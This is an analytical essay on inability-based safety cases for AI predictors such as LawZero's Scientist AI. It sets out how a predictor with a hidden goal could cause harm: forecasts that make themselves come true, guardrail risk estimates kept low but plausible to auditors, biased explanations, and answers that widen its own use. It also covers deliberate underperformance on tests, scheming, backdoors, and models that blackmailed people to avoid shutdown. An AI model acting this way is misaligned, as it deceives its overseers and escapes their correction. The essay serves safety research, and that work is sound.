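# Inability arguments for AI predictors and how they expire as capabilities grow

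## Predictors, hidden goals and the argument from inability

A predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that developers train to output probabilities or forecasts about statements, without training it to bring about any outcome. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build a very capable system of this kind. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents, which plan and act to reach goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that predictors are the safer path, and that a system that only explains and forecasts could still speed up science and check the actions that less trustworthy agents propose.

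People argue that a predictor is safe in two ways. One is the no-goals argument, that the system has no hidden aims, whatever it is able to do. The other is the inability argument, that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, whatever it or its users wanted. People usually support the inability argument with tests the system failed. It needs far less theory than the no-goals argument and can be very strong for a weak system, but it expires because developers keep making these systems more capable.

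### Three predictors

The most familiar predictor is a weather model, which takes in measurements and returns a chance of rain. Forecasters grade it by comparing its probabilities with the weather that follows.

A language model is also a predictor before developers train it to follow instructions. It has learned from a huge body of text to assign a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. As LawZero points out, these probabilities measure how likely a continuation is, not how likely a claim is to be true. If the training text were full of people insisting that the Earth is flat, an accurate model of that text would give "flat" a high probability. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) count such a model as free of goals relative to its training text. They add that instruction training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or code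 that calls the model in a loop can easily introduce goals afterwards. Even plain sampling can produce goal-seeking text, because the people who wrote the training text had goals.

LawZero's own design, the Scientist AI Predictor, aims at truth instead of text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe it in the most detail. A query has two parts, a context x and a statement y, and the target answer is

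P(y | x, D),

the probability of the statement given the context and the training data D. This is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a broad prior spread of belief over possible causal accounts of the world, with shorter accounts favoured, and shifts weight toward the accounts that explain the data well. A neural network, Q, learns to approximate the result. The training objective J(Q) is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every query, and positive otherwise.

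Software also rewrites every source in the data as one of two kinds of record, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven theorems become facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is false, but the society did make it in 2025, and only that fact enters the data as an observation. The Predictor must then assign a probability to the claim itself, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why somebody wrote it. Users later phrase their questions in the factual form, so that the Predictor estimates what is true instead of imitating what a person would say.

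The scaffold around the Predictor is ordinary code that calls the model and decides which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, it has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a listed harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a threshold. A predictor used this way is a guardrail. LawZero gives a toy case in which a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number leads to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. The example assumes that the Predictor can do the chemistry, so the protection comes from the decision to withhold the answer.

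Bengio and colleagues have so far listed requirements for contextualization but have not given a finished algorithm. Their accuracy results hold in the limit of ample data and computing power.

### How a predictor could acquire a goal

A hidden goal is a preference over outcomes that a predictor acquires in training without anyone specifying it, and that shapes its answers. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term implicit agency for this. Fornasiere and colleagues say a system has a goal to the extent that it favours one outcome over another, all else equal. On their account, a classifier trained on the standard log-likelihood score has no goal, because the score follows from the observations alone, but giving one class double weight in the score introduces a preference.

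Imitation is the most obvious way for a predictor to acquire a goal. People write to persuade, sell and threaten, and a model that continues their text accurately has to represent those drives somehow and may end up displaying them. LawZero gives the example of self-preservation, since humans generally do not want to die and researchers have observed AI systems resisting shutdown. In one Anthropic experiment that LawZero describes, models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail when they controlled a fictitious company's email account and faced shutdown. This is weaker evidence about predictors than it may seem, because the models are finished assistants, with much further training on top of text prediction, and the set-up was contrived. LawZero also concedes that researchers running such studies find signs of a goal without necessarily finding where it came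 from. So systems that began as text predictors can behave as if they had a drive to survive, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether text prediction alone produced it.

Rewards tied to the effects of answers are a more direct cause. When human raters score a model's replies, the model learns to please them, and flattery is a well-known result. Pure prediction has a subtler version of this problem. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the team's World Cup result accurately. He can do so by predicting a loss and then throwing the game.

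A hypothetical example shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose depositors read a predictor's forecast of whether their bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 50%, half of such banks fail. If it is 90%, enough depositors withdraw their money that nine in ten fail. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the usual logarithmic penalty (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened) averages 0.69 for the 50% forecast and only 0.33 for the 90% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A developer who compared two versions of the model after release and kept the one with the better score would keep the one that makes more banks fail. Grading a weather model on tomorrow's weather does no harm because forecasts don't affect the weather.

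The last route is possible even when the data and the reward are sound. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well. A network might score well by running its own search, toward an internal objective that happens to agree with good prediction on the training data but could diverge from it elsewhere. Researchers call such a network an inner optimiser. It is the hardest of these possibilities to exclude, because a developer could inspect the training objective and the data and find no fault.

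### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's remedy for the bank problem is consequence-invariant training. Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice among saved versions of the model reward or select a predictor for the effects of its released answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or merely desired. The network learns from a fixed dataset. If one of its answers changes the world, developers may record the change as an ordinary observation in a larger dataset for a later training run, but they never use it as a signal in the current run.

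The Predictor can still forecast consequences, which it must do to be useful as a guardrail. Training includes questions of the form "if your answer to this query were q, how likely would Y be?", for various values of q. The network is scored on how well its reply matches the posterior and gets no credit for Y happening. In the bank case, such a predictor should report a 50% chance of failure if 50% is announced and a 90% chance if 90% is announced. Both announcements are self-consistent, and Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the scaffold, under explicit criteria that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the prediction that commits least about the future, which here is 50%.

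Formally, the training objective must satisfy the symmetry J(Q) = J(σQ) for every rearrangement σ of the possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. Swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand therefore cannot change a predictor's score. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this property is hard to certify from a model's outward behaviour, and that it does not prevent a predictor from steering toward some targets. Their toy example is a random walk on the number line in which the predictor's forecasts influence the next step. A predictor with this symmetry cannot push the walk toward a chosen point on one side of zero, because it would have to push equally toward the mirror-image point, but it can push the walk back toward zero.

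Cutting the feedback removes rewards for effects by construction, provided developers keep to the rule. Contextualization targets imitation, but Bengio and colleagues say its assumptions need empirical tests in any concrete system. On the inner optimiser, they also argue that predictors capable of coordinated harm are rare among those that training might produce. They remain concerned that an optimiser in the network's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. The no-goals argument is therefore serious but has some unproven premises, so developers have reason to want a second argument that does not depend on it.

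### Capability and intention

Bengio says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that an AI must have both the capability and the intention to harm in order to cause serious harm other than by mistake. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents.) He says that evaluations deal with capability and that researchers need to keep tracking it. But capability will probably keep growing, so in the long run people have to work out how to control the AI's goals.

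The same point follows from simple probability. Let C be the event that a system is capable of catastrophe and I the event that it has a goal that would lead there. Intended harm requires both, so its probability is at most the smaller of P(C) and P(I). As long as good tests show that P(C) is tiny, the probability of intended harm is also tiny, whatever P(I) is. Once P(C) approaches one, the bound is P(I), and the safety argument depends entirely on the claim about goals.

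Bengio's two conditions concern goals inside the machine, but the intention to cause harm can also come from a user. Among millions of users some will have bad intentions, so for misuse the second condition is more or less always met, and a proof that the predictor has no goals would not help. Bengio and colleagues put misuse outside the scope of their safety argument for this component. An inability argument, where it succeeds, covers both hidden goals and malicious users, so losing it would matter more than Bengio's conditions suggest.

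### Four families of safety argument

A developer can use either claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Several British industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice to catastrophic risk from AI, where "safe enough" might mean a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over the period of deployment. It sorts the available arguments into four families and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The last column below applies this scheme to a predictor.

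| Family | Claim about the system | Why the diamond is safe | Version for a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions | The robber is an infant | It fails at tasks that every route to catastrophe requires |
| Control | It could not cause one given the developer's restrictions | The robber is in jail | A guardrail withholds its harmful answers |
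| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but would not | The robber does not steal | It has no goals that would bias its answers |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond | A more credible AI system vouches for it |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these families roughly in the order of the table as AI systems grow more powerful. They class non-agency, the absence of goal-directed tendencies, under trustworthiness, alongside truthfulness and obedience to instructions. This matters because non-agency is easily confused with inability. Fornasiere and colleagues, for instance, want their system to be highly intelligent yet "incapable of holding or pursuing goals". The word "incapable" makes this sound like an inability argument, but a system without goals is like a robber with no interest in diamonds, not one who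 cannot walk. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They propose limiting the first two while pursuing the third, so if LawZero succeeded, its predictor would be very able.

The two claims also need different evidence. The main evidence for inability comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something that a route to catastrophe requires, such as finding a weakness in a server's login system. A low score means little unless the testers first tried hard to get a high one. This effort, called elicitation, uses prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (further training on the task) to bring out the system's best performance. The evidence for the no-goals claim is how developers trained the system, on what data and with what rewards, and whether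 its behaviour stays the same across very different circumstances. Dangerous-capability evaluations can't settle this claim, because a predictor could fail them all and still have a hidden goal, or pass them all and have none.

Clymer and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might deliberately hide what they can do. A predictor with a hidden goal and enough skill could fail a test on purpose, so an inability argument based on a low score also relies on an assumption about the predictor's goals.

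## How a predictor's answers could lead to catastrophe

A predictor outputs only numbers and text, so any harm it causes happens through a person or program that acts on them. Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through its users' decisions. If the system had goals about the world, this influence would be a worry much as it is with agents.

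An evaluator can rule out a route from answer to catastrophe by showing that the predictor lacks an ability the route requires, but the inability argument holds only if every route is ruled out. For example, a model not skilled enough to persuade an official might still misjudge a proposed action. The four routes below are based on the uses people propose for predictors, and nobody has shown that no other routes exist.

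### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can alter them. They asked when a public prediction can still come true. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) restates their answer with a response function R, where R(q) is the outcome that follows when the forecaster announces q. The forecast comes true if q = R(q). If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and R has no jumps, at least one such value exists. Herbert Simon argued this by noting that a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

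Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the effect its modern name in *Performative Prediction*. Their example is a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a prediction as a causal intervention, like changing a price or policy, and cites the property site Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, holds that every prediction about people affects the outcome it predicts. That seems too strong, since a forecast nobody reads changes nothing, but it is about right for forecasts that people commission to act on.

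Simon's argument shows that a self-fulfilling value exists, but there may be more than one. In the bank case from the previous section, suppose that depositors stay calm if the announced figure is below 70%, and 50% of the banks fail. Otherwise they panic, and 90% fail. Announcements of 50% and 90% both come true, and a forecaster can't tell from the banks' accounts which one to publish. Any other figure is wrong, and a forecaster who corrects it after seeing the results will settle on 50% if they started at 60%, but on 90% if they started at 80%.

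Whoever chooses the figure therefore decides whether 50 or 90 of every 100 such banks fail. The choice influences the outcome even if it is random. A predictor with a hidden goal could use this choice to cause 40 extra failures without making an inaccurate forecast.

Better accuracy checks would not catch this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions that shape outcomes and still pass demanding accuracy tests can always be found efficiently, but that they are not always desirable. One such test is multi-calibration, which requires probabilities to match frequencies within many subgroups at once. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which repeated retraining leads to a self-consistent model that has the worst performance of any available model when its own effects are taken into account. These are toy constructions, so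 they don't show how often real forecasts go wrong this way.

Rewarding accuracy can favour false forecasts. Proper scoring rules set penalties so that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting honestly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast by letting the true chance move from p to αq + (1 − α)p when the forecaster announces q. Let p be 60% and α be one half. Announcing 60% is exactly right and incurs an average logarithmic penalty of 0.673. Announcing 80% raises the true chance to only 70%, so the forecast is ten points off, but the penalty falls to 0.639 because the event has become easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if a forecast's influence is bounded, scoring rules for yes-or-no questions can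 be designed to make the best report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one. They prove that this is impossible for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for exaggeration. But the scaffold that chooses between self-consistent values can compare only the consequences that the Predictor reports, so a few wrong answers about what each announcement would do could bias the choice. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking for a forecast on the assumption that nobody will ever see it. In the bank case this gives 50%, the calmer value. But such a forecast describes a world in which nobody read it, so it doesn't help a user who wants to know how people will react.

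Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling where the stakes are higher than a bank failure, which is not the kind of catastrophe that safety cases address. Suppose two hostile states both consult a predictor on whether the other will strike first, and each would strike early if it thought an attack likely. Either a low or a high forecast might then come true. To exploit this deliberately, a predictor would have to recognise that people will act on its answer, forecast how they would react to each possible answer, and rank the outcomes by its own preferences.

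### Harm estimates that are too low

When a predictor serves as a guardrail, software acts on its answers, often without anyone reading them. Suppose a large company runs many AI agents and sends every consequential action they propose through one predictor. The predictor checks 10,000 actions a day, including payments, software changes and orders for laboratory supplies. For each action, it outputs the probability of a listed harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if that probability is 1% or more. Suppose ten of the 10,000 actions really are dangerous.

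In the version Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, the predictor considers the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimates the risk that a proposed action violates at least one of them. They intend it for both narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, and general agents whose goals nobody trusts. If the agent has bad goals, it supplies and carries out the harmful plan, and the predictor only has to underestimate the risk of the right action. To do this, the predictor must recognise which actions serve its own goal and understand their real risk, which its operators already want it to do. It must also keep its false estimates plausible to auditors. A predictor could have these abilities even if it failed every test of planning or hacking.

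Accidental errors make such behaviour harder to detect. If the guardrail misses 1% of dangerous actions by accident, one gets through about every ten days, and an auditor has to work out whether each miss was deliberate.

Bengio and colleagues also point out in their 2026 paper that a series of acceptable decisions can add up to an unacceptable risk. They measure risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose each permitted action raises the log-odds of one particular disaster by 0.001, far too little to trigger a block. If the effects add, 10,000 actions raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into roughly 2%. This is close to a worst case, since most of a company's actions have nothing to do with any one disaster. But risk could accumulate this way even if every estimate were correct. Bengio and colleagues therefore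 list safety over the whole sequence as a separate condition for developers to check or assume, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases.

### Biased explanations, hypotheses and code

A predictor can also supply ideas that people adopt as their own. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, the system holds several theories that fit the existing data, and a companion network proposes experiments, favouring those that would best distinguish between them. People then run the experiments and add the results to the data. Biased proposals could leave out the experiment that would refute a favoured theory, and if nobody runs that experiment, the data never contradict the theory. Reviewers would struggle to notice, because honest systems leave things out too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network can miss a whole region of good theories, and that nobody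 can rule this out without trying every possible theory.

Code can carry a bias further, because engineers copy one program onto many machines. The predictor can influence which program they install without writing any code. If it gives one candidate a 92% chance of being correct and another 88%, the engineers may choose the first on that basis. A bias could also spread through AI development. Bengio and colleagues want their system to help researchers design superintelligent AI, suggest changes to agents during training, and pass on its general knowledge to narrower models through synthetic data. A bias in its answers could remain in other models after the developer had retired the original.

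This route requires the most capability from the predictor. It would need more expertise in the subject than the reviewers have, and it would have to predict both what they check and how a flaw will cause harm months later in circumstances it cannot control. For a weak system, tests of expert knowledge and long-range planning could plausibly rule out this route.

For a strong predictor, LawZero relies partly on the form of the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor assign a probability to each statement in its explanation, and training penalises a chain of reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. This discourages false reasoning, but it seems to do less to prevent explanations that make only true statements but leave out an inconvenient one.

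### Answers that extend the predictor's use

People who run a useful predictor will eventually ask it about itself. A hospital board might ask whether fewer patients would die if the predictor also approved prescriptions, or how likely a monthly audit is to find an error that daily monitoring missed. The board, a regulator or a minister then acts on the figure. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to catch harmful events, including a system persuading its operators to disable monitoring and a system giving evaluators false beliefs about its abilities or intentions.

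Persuasion of this sort may take very little rhetoric. Officials expand the use of systems with good records, so a predictor with a hidden goal could gain a larger role by answering accurately for years. It would need to be able to tell high-stakes questions from low-stakes ones and behave differently when the stakes are high.

The proposed predictor keeps no memory between queries, which would hinder a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues note that such an agent could still try to work out its situation from the wording of a question, so they recommend leaving any reference to the AI out of the query. Where that is impossible, they recommend stipulating in the query that the AI is cut off from the world. Neither remedy suits the hospital board, which wants to know what would happen if the hospital used the predictor.

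### Why coordination does not rescue the argument

A single wrong answer is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe, and Bengio and colleagues base much of their 2026 safety argument on this. They consider harms that require either many wrong guardrail answers or very large errors. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, severe harm to 100 initially healthy users might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 damaging replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of comparable predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say the 1% is only illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence.

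The theorem groups predictors with nearly the same training score into loss bands. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof is short if C_bad is assumed to be finite. The bound is useful only if both quantities are small enough, and nobody can yet compute either.

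The case for a small R_shell depends on two numbers. The first is what they call the harm coordination dimension, m_H, the effective number of independent harm-relevant errors that must occur together. The second, d_B, is the number of independent ways in which predictors in a band can differ, which is roughly the number of possible queries. In the simplest version, where errors are equally likely to point in any direction, the average share of a predictor's squared error in harm-relevant directions is m_H/d_B. If m_H is 100 and d_B is one million, that share is 0.01%. If danger requires ten times that share, their formula puts the fraction of dangerous predictors below 10⁻³⁰⁰. They warn that dangerous predictors can be far more common if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training score.

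These tiny fractions assume that the errors are independent. But the inability argument supposes that the predictor has a hidden goal, which would make its errors correlated. A fair coin would almost never land heads 10,000 times in a row, but a two-headed coin always would. Similarly, if 10,000 wrong approvals all follow from one preference, the effective number of independent errors might be close to one. If one training run in a million left such a preference, and the predictor had the skill to act on it, the probability of the pattern would be about one in a million instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

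Bengio and colleagues reply that the harmful pattern is rare whatever produces it, even an inner optimiser, and they may be right. But that is a reason to think training seldom produces a predictor with a harmful goal, so it belongs to the no-goals argument. An inability argument that relies on it therefore depends on claims about goals.

Coordinating wrong answers still takes skill, because a goal gives the errors a direction without making the predictor competent. If a harm needs n wrong answers, and a predictor with that harm as its goal produces each one with probability s, it produces all of them with probability sⁿ. The lack of memory makes some plans harder, especially those that depend on what happened earlier, but a standing preference can still affect every answer because the same network answers every query. Bengio and colleagues also allow the guardrail's input to include a history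 of past queries, which would restore some of the missing memory.

n depends on how many decisions are based on each answer. In the chatbot case, suppose that instead of checking every reply, the operator has the guardrail approve 100 scripted replies, each of which goes to all 100 users. The harm then requires 100 wrong answers. If the guardrail approves a new version of the chatbot as a whole, the harm requires only one. The table gives the chance of the complete pattern in each case. It uses the 1% from the original illustration for accidental errors and assumes a 99% success rate for deliberate ones.

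| What the guardrail approves | Decisions per answer | Wrong answers needed | Chance by independent accident | Chance with a goal and 99% success per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply to each user | 1 | 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Each scripted reply | 100 | 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 37% |
| The whole chatbot | 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 99% |

The first row overstates the difficulty of the deliberate case, because it counts anything short of 10,000 successes as failure. A predictor with a 99% success rate would still get about 9,900 damaging replies approved, and most of the users would probably come to harm. But each failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice. Either way, the skill required falls steeply as each answer covers more decisions, and in the last row even the protection against accidents is mostly gone.

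The company with 10,000 proposed actions a day could move down this table without any change to the model. Checking every action takes time and computing power, so managers might ask the predictor to rule on standing permissions instead. If each permission covers 1,000 actions, ten rulings cover a day's actions. An evaluator's earlier conclusion that the predictor could not keep up thousands of coordinated misjudgements would then no longer be relevant. So an inability argument has to state how many decisions depend on each answer, and it fails if the operator raises that number. The number would also rise if the predictor persuaded people to extend its use.

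### What each route requires

Three of the four routes depend heavily on predicting how people will respond to an answer. If evaluators could show that a predictor is bad at this, they would have good initial evidence against all three. However, a predictor that cannot forecast human reactions is also of limited use, and this ability tends to improve along with forecasting in general. Such evidence would do little to rule out the guardrail route, since software acts on the estimates and the agents may already supply the harmful plans. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of wrong answers each route might need under the conditions described above.

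| Route | What the predictor outputs | Who or what acts on it | Abilities needed to use the route for a goal | Fewest wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that change what they forecast | A public probability | Depositors, traders, voters, governments | Recognise that people will act on the answer; forecast their reaction to each possible value; rank the outcomes | None, if several values would come true |
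| Harm estimates that are too low | A probability of harm for a proposed action | Software that permits or blocks the action | Recognise actions that serve the goal; judge their real risk; keep false estimates plausible to auditors | One, if a single ruling covers enough |
| Biased explanations, hypotheses or code | Theories, proposed experiments, programs or ratings of them | Scientists, engineers, AI developers | Know the subject better than reviewers; anticipate their checks; plan for a distant payoff | None, if omission is enough |
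| Answers that extend the predictor's use | Forecasts about its own reliability and benefits | Managers, boards, regulators, ministers | Infer the situation from the question; forecast how decision-makers respond; tell small stakes from large ones | None while its role grows; the harm itself then follows another route |

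## From failed tests to a claim of inability

Evaluators can't safely test whether a predictor can cause a catastrophe, so they give it a safer task that a route to catastrophe would require. If it fails, they infer that it could not take that route. Clymer and colleagues split this inference into six premises, all of which are needed for the conclusion.

The company that sends 10,000 proposed actions a day through one guardrail is a useful test case for them. Suppose its safety team wants to show that the predictor could not deliberately let a catastrophic action through, even if training had given it a hidden goal.

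### The six premises

The team starts by listing strategies for causing the harm. Clymer and colleagues give this job to a red team, people who think like attackers, who ask what users or the system itself could do if nobody restricted the system. The red team should imagine that the developer has published the model, or left it on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. For the guardrail, the list might include an agent that proposes a damaging software change, which the predictor then rates at 0.2%, and a standing permission that covers a thousand bad actions. It would also have to include whatever outsiders could do with a copy.

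Each strategy then needs a proxy task, a safe task that the system must be able to do to carry out the strategy. Clymer and colleagues give three examples. For a terrorist who wants a bioweapon recipe from a chatbot, the proxy is scoring above 50% on a set of related questions. For a system that earns money and copies itself across the internet, the proxy is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. For a system that steals another model's weights, the proxy is spotting login weaknesses when given the relevant information.

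The Mechanical Turk task shows why tests for agents transfer badly to predictors. A predictor with no browser fails the task, but that isn't evidence about what it could do as a guardrail, where the agents already have browsers and the predictor only has to approve their actions. Most existing dangerous-capability evaluations score agents on tasks of this kind. A proxy test for the guardrail has to put a question to the predictor. The team could describe a harmful aim, show the predictor a hundred proposed actions and ask which ones advance that aim. Or it could show the predictor a false risk estimate with an explanation and ask how likely an auditor is to object.

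Next, the predictor has to fail these tasks even after fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on demonstrations of success, as the best method available. They give less weight to a failure after reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successful behaviour that the model happens to try. In the guardrail case, a demonstration would be a low estimate for a dangerous action, with an explanation that convinced an auditor. The team would train a copy of the predictor on these demonstrations. If the copy still couldn't mislead anyone after thousands of them, that would be decent evidence that the original couldn't either.

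The claim of inability also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the predictor has. Clymer and colleagues say that nobody understands well when it does. One problem is that people write the demonstrations, and a predictor may have a better way of misleading auditors than any the writers thought of.

The inability must also last for as long as the system is in use. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that is unable to help develop a biological weapon until it has trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and worked out the missing steps. The claim that an inability will last is easier to defend for LawZero's Predictor, which learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't change between training runs. But LawZero could still change the system around it, for example by adding a history of past queries to its input.

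Finally, the red team has to be about as inventive as its adversaries. Clymer and colleagues accept that the team will miss some strategies, so the developer has to argue that it is good enough relative to likely attackers, given their resources and motives. In the guardrail case, the adversary could also be the predictor. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a system plans well, since a poor planner is unlikely to find a strategy that the red team missed. A predictor doesn't draw up plans, but it can rate plans from another program, and together they make a planner. A fair test of planning would have to include that program.

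For a predictor, the premise about proxy tasks looks weakest. The guardrail route needs three abilities. Judging risk is what the company bought the predictor to do. Recognising which actions serve a goal is the same kind of forecasting, applied to a different outcome. Keeping false estimates plausible also takes forecasting, because the predictor has to guess what an auditor will notice. So the team will find few tasks that are both necessary for the harm and too hard for a good predictor. Someone evaluating a coding agent has more such tasks to choose from, because escaping from a server requires skills that writing ordinary code does not.

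### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm by scheming

The safety team could be claiming either of two things. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(catastrophe | will scheme).

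A scheming-inability argument is meant to show that the first factor is small. A harm-inability argument allows that the system might scheme and is meant to show that the last factor is small, without relying on any safeguards. The middle factor is about goals, and Balesni and colleagues think the science is too immature to be the main basis of a safety case. If a developer cautiously sets the middle factor to 1 and the other two to 5% and 10%, the product is 0.5%, which is five times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention as a possible limit.

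On this account, a system can scheme only if it realises that someone with opposing goals has influence over it. It must also see that it should play along for now, evade that person's oversight or try to change their goals, and be able to act on this. A strong predictor probably has most of the knowledge involved, because people scheme, and forecasting what a dishonest contractor will do before an inspection requires following the contractor's reasoning. A test that asks about schemers would not distinguish a predictor that only has this knowledge from one that also uses it for a goal of its own, so a high score would rule out the inability argument without showing that the predictor schemes.

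Balesni and colleagues also distinguish scheming that a monitor can read in a model's output from scheming that happens entirely inside the network. A guardrail that returns only a number gives a monitor nothing to read, but it also has less room to reason. Balesni and colleagues allow that a model might be unable to scheme if it can't write out intermediate steps.

Proving that a predictor can't scheme doesn't rule out some other harms. Other researchers have fine-tuned a model to insert weaknesses into code under certain conditions, and Balesni and colleagues point out that such a model need not be able to devise the plan itself. Similarly, a predictor used as a guardrail might give low estimates whenever a certain supplier's name appears. Someone who had tampered with the training data could exploit this without the predictor ever having to reason about oversight.

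Harm inability would cover that case, but it often depends on the setting. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that can't use them because it serves as a classifier with no space to write. The guardrail is such a classifier, so it can't persuade anyone. But the guardrail route requires only a wrong approval, which this restriction doesn't prevent.

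### A template from cybersecurity

Evaluators have the most experience writing inability arguments about cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into claims specific enough to test. The right-hand column below adapts this argument to the guardrail.

| Step | Cyber template | Guardrail |
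|---|---|---|
| Objective | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The predictor could not deliberately let a catastrophic action through |
| Risk model | It helps a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in the field could | It approves a damaging software change that an agent proposes |
| Proxy task | Exercises in which the player must find a string of text hidden in a computer system | Giving planted dangerous changes low estimates that survive an audit |
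| Threshold | The score of a real apprentice who has only web search | The score of an ordinary engineer trying to fool the same auditors |
| Evaluation | Automated agents, or people working with the system | Fine-tuned copies, with auditors who don't know which estimates are false |

Two features of the template are worth copying. Goemans and colleagues attach each defeater, or way the argument could fail, to the claim it threatens. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the system does badly on. They also separate familiar attacks from novel ones and admit that nobody can test for novel attacks in advance. For those, they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline, though they concede that developers have strong incentives to keep it running.

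In their template, Goemans and colleagues concentrate on the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. This shortcut may not work for predictors, because it assumes that what is easy for people is easy for the system. A predictor could be very bad at writing an attack that a student could manage and still be excellent at estimating whether an attack would work.

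### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model, deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if its goals were not what the developers intended. Gemini is an assistant that can use tools, so the case is only a rough guide to predictors, but few developers have set out such an argument so explicitly. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its structure and then try to find flaws in it.

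The argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could sabotage code, research or decisions only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching. The second is that tests show the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the model is unable to carry out such sabotage.

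Evidence that the model lacks both abilities may give little more protection than evidence that it lacks one, because abilities tend to improve together and a model that deliberately underperformed in one set of tests would presumably do so in the other. If evaluators put the chance that the model secretly has each ability at 10%, the chance that it has both is 1% if the two are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they are not.

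Eleven tests of situational awareness check whether a model uses what it knows about its situation to lift a constraint on itself. According to Barrett and colleagues, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports that an experimental version did not reach the alert threshold. Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors within about four months.

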